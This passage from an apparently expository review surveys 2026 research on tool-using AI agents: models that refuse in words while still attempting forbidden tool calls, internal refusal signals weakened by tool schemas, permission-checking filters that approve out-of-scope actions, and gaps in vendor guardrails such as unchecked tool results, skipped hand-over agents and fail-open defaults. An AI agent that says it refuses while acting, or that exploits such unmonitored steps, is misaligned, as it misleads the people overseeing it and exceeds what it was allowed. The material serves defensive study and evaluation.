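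Even with the safety paragraph, models refused in words but still attempted at least one forbidden call in 219 runs, about one in twenty. All six models did this. They attempted one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52. Almost half of the 219 runs came from the legal setting. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that the language of privilege and confidentiality reliably produces a refusal in the reply while the calls still go ahead.

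The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is the more useful figure for anyone who monitors an agent by reading its replies. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7%. With the safety paragraph, rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look, because the benchmark scores the final reply, which comes after all the tool calls. A model could have fetched a record, read it and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that this explains the runs with a single forbidden call, because the model made that one call and stopped. I don't find this convincing, since a model that changed course after reading the record could also make one call and then refuse. They do accept that the order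 of events can't settle every case, and they argue that the query is itself a violation, which a person whose record the model had opened would probably agree with.

Under the neutral prompt, refusing in words while still making the tool call (GAP) was a less common failure than LEAK for every model. GAP rates ranged from 2% to 21%, while LEAK rates ranged from 11% for Claude to 57% for GLM.

### Caution or just fewer calls

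Claude's lead in the table needs careful interpretation because, under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of the runs with forbidden requests. Among runs with at least one call, its safe share was 24%, not far above the 11% to 15% of the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoided tools and did not apply the rules better. That seems too harsh. Making no call is the right response to a request for data that the assistant must not touch, so excluding those runs excludes the model's successes. Comparing how readily each model uses its tools on legitimate requests would be a fairer test of whether it avoids them in general.

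DeepSeek was the only model whose share of safe runs rose when the prompt encouraged tool use, from 21% to 50%. This happened because it made fewer calls of every kind, and the share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Nobody has explained why it made fewer calls. DeepSeek also made forbidden calls in 14.2% of its legitimate runs, compared with 3.8% across all models, so some of its failures probably reflect careless overuse of tools rather than a willingness to help with something harmful.

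The simulated tools make all these numbers look worse than they would in a real deployment. The tools have no login or permission checks, and they return all their data whatever the query. In most of the settings, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. A real database might reject the same call or return only the records the user is allowed to see. The results are still useful as a measure of what models attempt, but they don't measure how much data would get out.

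Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, tested three agents on scenarios modelled on real deployments rather than simulated misuse, and also found differences between what the agents claimed and what they did. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

### What enforcement changed

Cartagena and Teixeira also ran their requests with a layer of rules outside the model. In one mode, the layer only logged forbidden calls, while in another it blocked them, returned a message explaining the denial and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, the blocking mode reduced LEAK rates for all six models, with reductions ranging from 6 points for Claude to 31 for GLM.

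Blocking forbidden tool calls didn't detectably reduce the model's attempts to make them. The largest difference in TC-safe rates between runs with blocking and runs without any monitoring was 4.5 points, and the sample was too small to reliably detect differences below about 10 to 13 points. *Mind the GAP* therefore describes enforcement as catching forbidden calls without changing the model's behaviour.

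The design made a deterrent effect hard to find, though. The model didn't know the rules were active until the program denied a call. By then it had already attempted a forbidden call, which is enough to fail TC-safe. The result doesn't show whether a model would behave differently if the developer warned it beforehand.

Attempts to make forbidden tool calls matter even when outside rules block them, because each one is another chance to find a call that the rules don't cover. A count of successful violations leaves these attempts out. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured attempts and completed violations separately in a simulated bank with a limit on each transfer. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the program blocked such transfers. When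 the program let them through, 41% of runs ended with one. Without tools, the same model never recommended breaking the rules. Llama 3.1 is an old model and the simulation covered only one type of task, so the percentages won't carry over to current agents, but the reasons for logging blocked attempts still apply.

Outside enforcement also creates a subtler risk, because a model may rely on it instead of refusing. Cartagena and Teixeira used a keyword program to sort the reasoning that some models wrote before acting in unsafe runs, so the figures are approximate. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, the reasoning identified a problem, but the model went ahead anyway. In one example, the model reasoned that it could make the calls and let the tools' access controls decide whether the user had permission. The controls were switched on in that run and blocked the calls. A developer who was counting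 on the model to refuse might not have had any controls in place.

### One request in chat and with tools

The GAP benchmark compares a model's words and tool calls within the same run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model handles a request in plain chat with how it handles a matching request when tools are available. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and come in sets of three: one with no tools, one with tools and ordinary wording, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Each model faced 384 harmful sets and 384 benign ones. Twenty fixed rules checked the tool names and arguments for problems such as a request for protected data or a missing approval.

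Their main measure is conditioned divergence. It is the share of requests refused in chat for which the matching prompt with tools leads to an unsafe call. If $T_R$ is the group of harmful sets in which the model refused the chat version, then

$$\Delta = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{the tool version of } t \text{ leads to an unsafe call}\}|}{|T_R|}$$

Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful chat prompts, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, about 150 of those 289 requests led to an unsafe call, so the conditioned divergence was 150/289, or 52%. The calculation excludes requests that the model accepted in chat, so a model doesn't get a high or low score just because it seldom refuses.

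The last column below gives the unsafe share among requests the model did not refuse in chat, which can be calculated from the other rates Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call with tools, no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
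| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In every model, an unsafe tool call was less likely after a refusal in chat. A refusal roughly halved the risk for Llama but barely reduced it for Qwen, and a developer who had tested the two only in chat would have thought them equally safe. Command R's score is low partly because it rarely uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

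Pressure in the wording raised divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced divergence for every model, though by different amounts. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%, but Mistral's only from 25% to 23%.

These are small or fairly old models, and Gupta and colleagues scored the calls without executing them. Also, the prompts with tools mention the tools and ask for their use, while the chat prompts don't, so either the wording or the tools themselves could cause the difference.

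In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm while changing the surrounding instructions step by step. Describing the model as an agent, without giving it tools, made little difference. Showing it the relevant tools while telling it to answer in prose reduced refusals in all eight models, by between 6 and 39 percentage points. Telling it to make the call reduced them further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% with the tools in view and 10% when told to make the call. For Gemma-4-12B, a newer model, the rates were 94%, 87% and 78%.

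Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a judge model assessed the chat replies while a program looked for tool calls in the other conditions. But the same program scored the last two steps, so the change in scoring method can't explain the difference between them. If the effect of just showing the tools is real, the shop's refund tool could weaken the assistant's refusals even in conversations unrelated to refunds.

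### The refusal signal inside the model

With open models, researchers can look at the internal vectors as well as the output. Gupta and colleagues took the vector at the last token before the model starts its answer. They averaged it over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

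The refusal signal for a new prompt with vector $v$ is $v \cdot \hat{r}$, which measures how far the prompt lies in the harmful direction $\hat{r}$. Four of the five models had a weaker signal when tools were present, and Llama showed no measurable change.

A weak signal predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. The signal is good enough to be useful for monitoring, but it would be a poor basis for blocking calls automatically, because even at 0.86 it ranks about one such pair in seven wrongly.

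If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues tested this by resetting the signal in each run with tools to its value for the matching chat prompt. That stopped 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 13% of Llama's and 34% of Command R's. It stopped 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. In all five models, most of the improvement came from the model making no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, between 80% and 96% were unsafe.

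The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than what it does when it acts. Llama's results show most clearly why the predictions shouldn't be overinterpreted. It had the highest AUC of the five models, yet tools didn't weaken its signal and restoring the signal helped least. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat prompts, not fewer as one would expect, so the direction isn't a simple switch for refusal. Refusal may depend on several directions, or on other layers and tokens, in which case adjusting one number would miss most of what controls it.

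Strengthening the signal beyond its normal level reduced unsafe calls, but often reduced benign tool use too. At the highest setting that still produced coherent text, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, while its tool use on benign prompts fell from 66% to 48%. For Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten benign ones. A smaller adjustment reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing its benign tool use.

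Rodríguez and colleagues found that, in their eight models, a direction that separates harmful from benign requests in chat still does so fairly well when tools are present, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. The models still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, but their threshold for refusal is higher with tools. In chat, most of the models refused even the mildest harmful requests in the test, whereas with tools they tended to refuse only those that registered as more harmful.

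### The format of the tool definitions

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced part of the effect to the format of the tool definitions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. The researchers added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured how well a refusal direction from chat still separated harmful requests from benign ones. The tool definitions reduced this separation the most, lowering the AUC from 0.927 in chat to 0.740. Rewriting the definitions as plain text with the same information raised it to 0.885. Keeping the schema but replacing its meaningful words with nonsense gave only 0.776.

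One proposed explanation is that training repeatedly pairs tool schemas with taking action, so a schema itself may become a cue to act. SafeKeep, a simple remedy based on this idea, has the model first judge the request with the tools described in plain text. The model receives the usual schemas only if it judges the request safe. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same two-step check with the schemas left in place reached 45.0%, so the change of format accounted for about half of the gain.

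GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing more harmful requests with the schema (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%), although it handled fewer requests correctly overall. The tests also used fixed requests that nobody adapted to the defence. I would treat SafeKeep as a promising addition to a pipeline, but not as a fix for the underlying problem.

### Whether refusal training carries over

Developers already know how to train models to refuse in text, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether that training also teaches models when not to call a tool. The study used seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each with a single tool that fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page, and a matching benign request asked only for a summary of the same page. The study measured whether the model chose to fetch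 the page, before it had seen any of the contents.

The models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests, and for at least 95% of the benign ones. They responded to more than the topic, since six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time when a request about the same harmful topic had a protective or educational purpose. Once a model had fetched a page for a harmful request, its answer was harmful in 74.5% of cases on average.

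The model also refused in words in 33.6% of those fetches. This is stronger evidence than the GAP figures that a model can refuse in words and still make the call, because the refusal appeared in the same turn as the call, before the program had returned the page. The refusal couldn't have been a reaction to what the page said.

Withholding the call didn't always help, however. Nawal and colleagues divide the total risk into two parts:

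$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the remaining cases, for a total of 67.2%. A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models, even though two of the Llama models produced far less harm overall.

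To test the training question, they fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training data contained no tools, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test.

| Model in *Before Retrieval Begins* | Harmful requests, page fetched before training | Harmful requests, page fetched after | Benign requests, page fetched before | Benign requests, page fetched after |
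|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, learning to refuse in words clearly reduced harmful fetches and left normal tool use nearly intact. Llama-3.2-3B also stopped fetching about a fifth of the harmless pages. The other three runs failed. Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool-call tokens, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, so they scored perfectly on harmful requests but could no longer do the task.

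These failures may be due more to the training recipe than to the models. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one random seed throughout, whereas a developer would normally adjust the settings for each model. The successes are therefore more informative. They show that, at least in some models, the decision to write a refusal and the decision to call a tool can share some mechanisms. But even the best of these three fetched the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

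Simpler measures left a similar share of harmful fetches in place. Adding a safety warning to the system prompt and making the tool description more restrictive lowered the average rate of harmful fetches across six models from 57.4% to 43.2%, but raised it slightly for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are for a tool that only reads, and fetching a page about a harmful topic can be legitimate, for instance when an agent moderates content. Nawal and colleagues did not test tools that send messages or make payments, nor did they train models directly on when to withhold a call. The shop would need both kinds of evidence before relying on a trained refusal to protect its refund tool.

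## Which steps of a pipeline a content filter inspects

If the shop can't rely on a trained refusal to protect its refund tool, it might add a content filter. A filter works whether or not the main model refuses, but it can classify only the text that the program passes to it. Even a filter that catches every insult in the assistant's replies will miss an insult in an email if the program never passes it the emails.

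### A refund after a hand-over

OpenAI's agent toolkit, the Agents SDK, has three kinds of automatic checks, called guardrails. An input guardrail checks the user's message, an output guardrail checks the final reply, and a tool guardrail checks a tool's arguments before it runs or its result afterwards. Developers attach input and output guardrails to agents, and tool guardrails to tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when several agents handle a request in turn, the toolkit applies only the first one's input guardrails and only the output guardrails of the one that writes the final reply. A tool guardrail covers only the function tools that the developer attached it to.

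These limits are easy to miss in a pipeline with more than one agent. For example, the shop's triage agent might receive every message and pass complaints about damaged goods to a refund agent, which handles them from there.

| Step | Guardrails that run |
|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Input guardrails on the triage agent |
| The refund agent takes over | No input or output guardrails |
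| The search returns a help page | Those on the search tool, if any |
| The refund agent calls the refund tool | Those on the refund tool, if any |
| The refund agent emails a confirmation | Those on the email tool, if any |
| The refund agent writes the reply | Output guardrails on the refund agent |

A developer worried about fraud might put a strict input guardrail on the refund agent, since that agent handles the money. The guardrail would never run in this pipeline, because the refund agent is never first. Testing might not reveal the mistake. If the developer tested the refund agent on its own, it would be the first agent, and the guardrail would run.

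The output guardrail also misses the email, because the email's text is an argument in a tool call and not part of the final output. A guardrail that removes other customers' addresses from replies won't remove them from emails, so the shop needs the same filter on the email tool.

Tool guardrails cover function tools, which developers define themselves. As of March 2026, they did not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or several built-in tools, according to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide for the JavaScript version of the toolkit.

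### Blocking and parallel checks

An input guardrail can run before the agent starts (blocking) or at the same time (parallel). If the check takes $c$ seconds and the agent takes $m$ seconds, the customer waits

$$T_{\text{blocking}} = c + m \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(c, m)$$

Agents usually take longer than filters, so running the check in parallel often adds no waiting time. However, any tool call made less than $c$ seconds after the agent starts can run before the verdict arrives. The JavaScript toolkit runs the check in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers.

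The shop's agent looks up the order and searches the help pages before it issues a refund, so a one-second check would normally finish in time. But the refund doesn't wait for the check, so a slow check could finish too late. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. The shop could also keep the parallel check on the message and add a guardrail that runs before the refund tool. Only customers getting a refund would then wait longer.

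Replies involve the same trade-off. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through its Bedrock service, and developers can attach a guardrail, a type of content filter, to each request they send through Bedrock's Converse API. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes two options for replies that stream to the customer piece by piece. The guardrail can finish assessing each piece before it is sent, or the text can be sent while the assessment continues. With the second option, a customer may read part of a reply before the guardrail flags it.

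### When a check cannot run

A filter is itself a program, often one that calls another model, and it can crash or time out. A pipeline that fails open lets the action through when this happens, while one that fails closed stops it. If a share $q$ of checks fail to run, and a working filter misses a share $r$ of harmful texts, the share of harmful texts that get through is

$$P_{\text{open}} = q + (1-q)\,r \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{\text{closed}} = (1-q)\,r$$

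With $q$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, the results are 10.9% and 9.9%. Failing open therefore adds one percentage point on average, and avoids turning away one honest customer in a hundred. The average is misleading because failures tend to come together. During an outage $q$ is 100%, and a filter that fails open lets everything through.

OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library, which adds ready-made checks to a developer's existing code. It fails open by default. For example, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for the library, a check with an invalid model name can't run, but the library reports that nothing triggered and continues. In that case $q$ stays at 100% until somebody notices the problem. A strict setting makes the library raise an error instead of continuing.

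OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict setting "fail-secure". These are the usual terms for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out. Likewise, a "fail-safe" filter stops blocking when it fails, which is the opposite of what a developer might assume from the name. The default was the same in the November 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Quickstart* and was still in place in February 2026. Developers on later versions should check the setting or set it themselves.

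For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises the opposite, failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard from Microsoft, also provides for failing closed when policy evaluation breaks down. The shop could apply different rules to different tools, letting a help-page search continue without its filter but refusing to send money until the check on the refund tool works again.

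### Tool calls and tool results at other providers

A guardrail on an AWS Converse request inspects the prompt and the text of the response. It doesn't inspect tool definitions, tool call arguments or tool results. This is true of every type of filter AWS offers, including the one that detects prompt attacks. If the shop's search tool returned a help page with a hostile comment, the comment would reach the model unfiltered. If the program instead pasted the same page into the message as ordinary text, the guardrail would normally inspect it.

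Developers can also mark the parts of a message that they want the guardrail to assess. Once they mark any part, most filters skip the rest. This avoids repeatedly checking the developer's own fixed text, but if the developer marks only the user's latest message, these filters also skip everything else in the conversation.

AWS added two other options in June 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an API that can run individual checks at any step of an agent's loop. The checks return scores between 0 and 1. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, they never block or remove anything themselves, so the shop's own code has to act on the scores. A day later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks at a gateway, a separate program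 between the agent and its tools. These checks can block, and they cover the inputs of each call through the gateway and the outputs of each authorised action. They run outside the agent's code, so a mistake in that code can't switch them off.

Microsoft's Foundry platform can also filter tool calls and tool results. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its underlying model, but if a developer assigns one to the agent, it fully replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks messages and replies for violent content but has no such control for tools, so Foundry scans neither the tool calls nor the results for violence.

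The rule is different for hosted agents, which developers package themselves and run on Microsoft's platform. If the developer leaves out the guardrail setting, the agent runs without a content safety guardrail, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, Foundry applies its default policy. A team that moves its assistant to a hosted agent could therefore lose its filter unintentionally by leaving out the setting.

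NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a software library that developers run themselves. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks for five stages, including tool execution, and notes that input and output checks are the most common. IORails, a newer engine in the library, checks that each tool call names a declared tool and has arguments that fit its schema. It also checks that each tool result belongs to an earlier call, and both checks fail closed.

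These IORails checks cover only structure. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* specifies that the engine runs no content-safety check on tool results, so a hostile comment in a well-formed help page would pass. A response that contains tool calls and no text also skips the text filters on output. The engine is experimental and off by default. Its tool checks fail closed on every request, but if a developer misspells the name of one, the library falls back to its older engine, runs none of the new tool checks, and only logs a warning. Developers can use an option that turns this warning into an error.

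| Safeguard | Messages and replies | Tool calls | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK, guardrails on agents | First agent's input, last agent's output | No | No |
| Agents SDK, guardrails on tools | No | Function tools that carry one | Function tools that carry one |
| Bedrock, guardrail on a Converse request | Yes | No | No |
| Bedrock, AgentCore gateway | If they pass through the gateway | If they pass through the gateway | If they pass through the gateway |
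| Foundry, guardrail on an agent | Yes | Preview, if configured | Preview, if configured |
| NeMo Guardrails, IORails engine | Yes, if configured | Structure only | Structure only |

The products change quickly, so some of these entries may soon be out of date. The shop will probably still need to check which steps a filter inspects, because "we have guardrails switched on" can describe any row of the table.

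### RAIL Guard

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared checking a model's text with checking its tool calls. They tested their own product on 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Four models ran each scenario under four conditions, for 1,600 runs per condition. The first condition had no check. In the second, an assessment of the model's text decided whether the tool could run. In the third, the product assessed the proposed tool call, together with the user's request and the agent's reasoning, before the call ran. The fourth added repair, in which the agent could revise its plan after learning why the check had blocked a call.

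| Unsafe tool calls carried out | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Check on text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Check on the tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Check on the tool call, with repair | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The percentages for each model correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 250, not 400, so they probably cover only the scenarios that the annotators labelled unsafe. If so, the four conditions produced 106, 81, 77 and 71 unsafe calls per 1,000 runs.

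The check on tool calls did better than no check by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.027), while the check on text narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.060). Compared directly, the two checks differed by only four runs in 1,000, which could easily be chance (p = 0.744), so the results don't show that checking calls works better than checking text. Adding repair increased the reduction in unsafe calls from 27% to 33%, the paper's headline figure, but this extra benefit could also be chance (p = 0.614).

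Claude accounts for much of the near-tie between the two checks. For the other three models together, the check on text reduced unsafe calls from 86 to 75 in 750 runs, and the check on tool calls reduced them to 60. For Claude, the check on text did much better, leaving 6 unsafe calls in 250 runs, compared with 17 for the check on tool calls. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency not to call the tool when it refuses in text. That can't be the whole explanation, because runs without a tool call were already safe when there was no check. Perhaps Claude's text expressed doubts even when it called the tool, and the filter detected them.

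Only one of the 1,600 runs without a check combined a written refusal with an unsafe call, far fewer than Cartagena and Teixeira found. The line between safe and unsafe actions was clearer in these scenarios, the models were mostly newer, and the count included only refusals that came at the same time as the call. The models made almost all of their unsafe calls in this test without objecting, so a monitor that searched replies for refusals would have missed those calls.

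The checks had little effect on legitimate tasks. The models completed between 70.2% and 71.3% of them in all four conditions, and the checks wrongly flagged about 2% of cases. A chart in the same paper shows completion rates of 34% to 38%, also with little change. In 31 attempts at repair, no agent switched to a different unsafe call.

Even so, about two-thirds of the unsafe calls went through in the best condition. In system administration, the rate fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%. The product assessed each of those calls before execution, so better placement would not have stopped them. The test was also not adaptive.

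### A check beside the tool

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) found that a control's coverage depends on where it is placed, and that no single placement offered both broad coverage and a full view of the content. A pipeline therefore usually needs checks in more than one place.

The providers largely agree that one of those checks should sit next to any tool whose actions have consequences. OpenAI tells developers not to rely only on agent-level guardrails if they need to check every custom tool call, and to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect." In the shop, a check on the refund tool would run whichever agent called it and whichever branch the router had chosen. A pause for human approval works the same way. The toolkit stops before the tool runs, saves the state of the run and resumes once someone approves or rejects the call, even if the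 request comes from an agent further down the chain.

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* recommends checking incoming data, a tool's arguments before the call and the tool's result. The check on arguments can be lighter than a full content filter and tailored to the tool, and AWS suggests including simple rules to keep it fast. Simple rules also cover what a content filter can't. For example, the sample code passes only text arguments to the filter, so a refund amount stored as a number would need its own rule.

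If the check beside the tool is itself a model, the shop also has to decide what that model should read. OpenAI's cybersecurity advice is to give the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. That is sensible for refunds too, because a reviewer that read the whole conversation would see the hostile comment from the help page, which might hijack the reviewer as well.

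## How well content filters judge tool calls and retrieved text

Most filters that judge tool calls are language models that developers have trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Meta built Llama Guard by training a general Llama model to classify prompts and replies under a list of harm categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and covers 119 languages and dialects.

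These filters write their verdict as text. Just before the label, the model has a score $z$ for every possible next token, and the scores for the two labels give a probability:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The program blocks the text if this probability passes a threshold, which is 0.5 if the program accepts the more likely label. A lower threshold blocks more unsafe text but also more safe text. Evaluating a filter therefore requires two scores: its detection rate, the share of unsafe items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of safe items it flags.

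Content filters are trained mostly on messages that are harmful in themselves, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon. An unauthorised tool call may look nothing like these messages. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) give the example of an agent that pays an invoice to the right vendor for the right amount when the user had authorised only a review.

### The same call with and without permission

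Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, measured how often filters miss differences in permission. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation, such as a refund, and four versions of the evidence about who had permission. Two versions allowed the operation and two forbade it, for example because someone had revoked the permission. A filter that always gives the same answer judges half of the versions correctly.

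Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 permitted operations in the test and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Jing and colleagues included it as a control because its harm categories don't cover permission. Two other language models judged all 160 cases correctly: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model given the policy in its prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a filter that takes a written policy.

A filter can block every forbidden operation even when it isn't working properly. In one run, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to write a structured review, and none of the 80 forbidden operations went through. But the program blocked 58 of them only because it couldn't parse the model's answer, and it let through only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the program forced the same model to use a valid format, the program still blocked every forbidden operation and let through 71 of the permitted ones.

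Adding a second filter can also add more errors than it removes. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. Running Safeguard after Qwen removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests.

All these filters received the rules and the evidence, but a filter in a real pipeline may have neither. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each have a mode in which a separate model approves actions in place of the user. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran all three on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The approving models allowed 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked authorised actions about as often as forbidden ones.

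Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that they meant only their own. Real users also leave out such details, though it seems harsh to blame a checker for not guessing them. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

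| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence about scope. Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with the stronger model, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of checking, which the product treats as a block. Adding the sentence also helped the agents themselves, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated.

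The shop could probably improve a refund filter most easily by giving it the €100 limit, the 30-day rule and the customer's order number.

### What a filter represents and what it reports

Jiao and Anderson looked inside filter models to find out whether the models fail to detect unauthorised actions or detect them but don't report them. They distinguish evidence of harmful content, which is visible in a request or an action, from evidence of unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits with the tool it calls, the permission behind it or the source of the instruction.

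One study used matched pairs of runs, one safe and one unsafe, for each kind of evidence, and measured how often a filter gave the unsafe run the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. On 258 pairs that differed in harmful content, three filters scored above 0.7. On 180 pairs that differed in tool use, all three scored 0.5 or lower.

The filters' internal vectors held more information. Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference between the vectors for unsafe and safe runs to get a direction, much as Gupta and colleagues did for refusal. They then ranked new pairs along that direction. With the filters' vectors, this method ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker at the last layer, from which the filter produces its label. The directions for the two kinds of evidence were nearly at right angles, so a filter trained to detect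 one won't necessarily detect the other.

The tool-use pairs are an odd sample of unsafe behaviour, however. Both runs in a pair have identical messages and an identical final call, but in one run the called tool's definition is missing some information, such as descriptive names for its arguments. Nobody reran the agents to see whether this caused any harm, so a filter that scores the two runs equally is not obviously wrong. The result shows that a filter can detect a relevant detail internally without using it in its verdict, but not that the filters would internally detect a stolen refund.

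The tests on full benchmarks are closer to real use. Jiao and Anderson assembled 9,487 recorded runs from six benchmarks and tested the content filters Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, along with AgentDoG, a filter trained on agent runs. They compared these with TACIT, their own method, which trains a small classifier on the internal vectors of an unmodified language model. The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

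$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. The TACIT column shows results on each benchmark after training only on the other five.

| Benchmark | Runs | Unsafe runs | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 | 301 | 43.5 | 64.8 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
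| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 1,080 | 34.6 | 48.2 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
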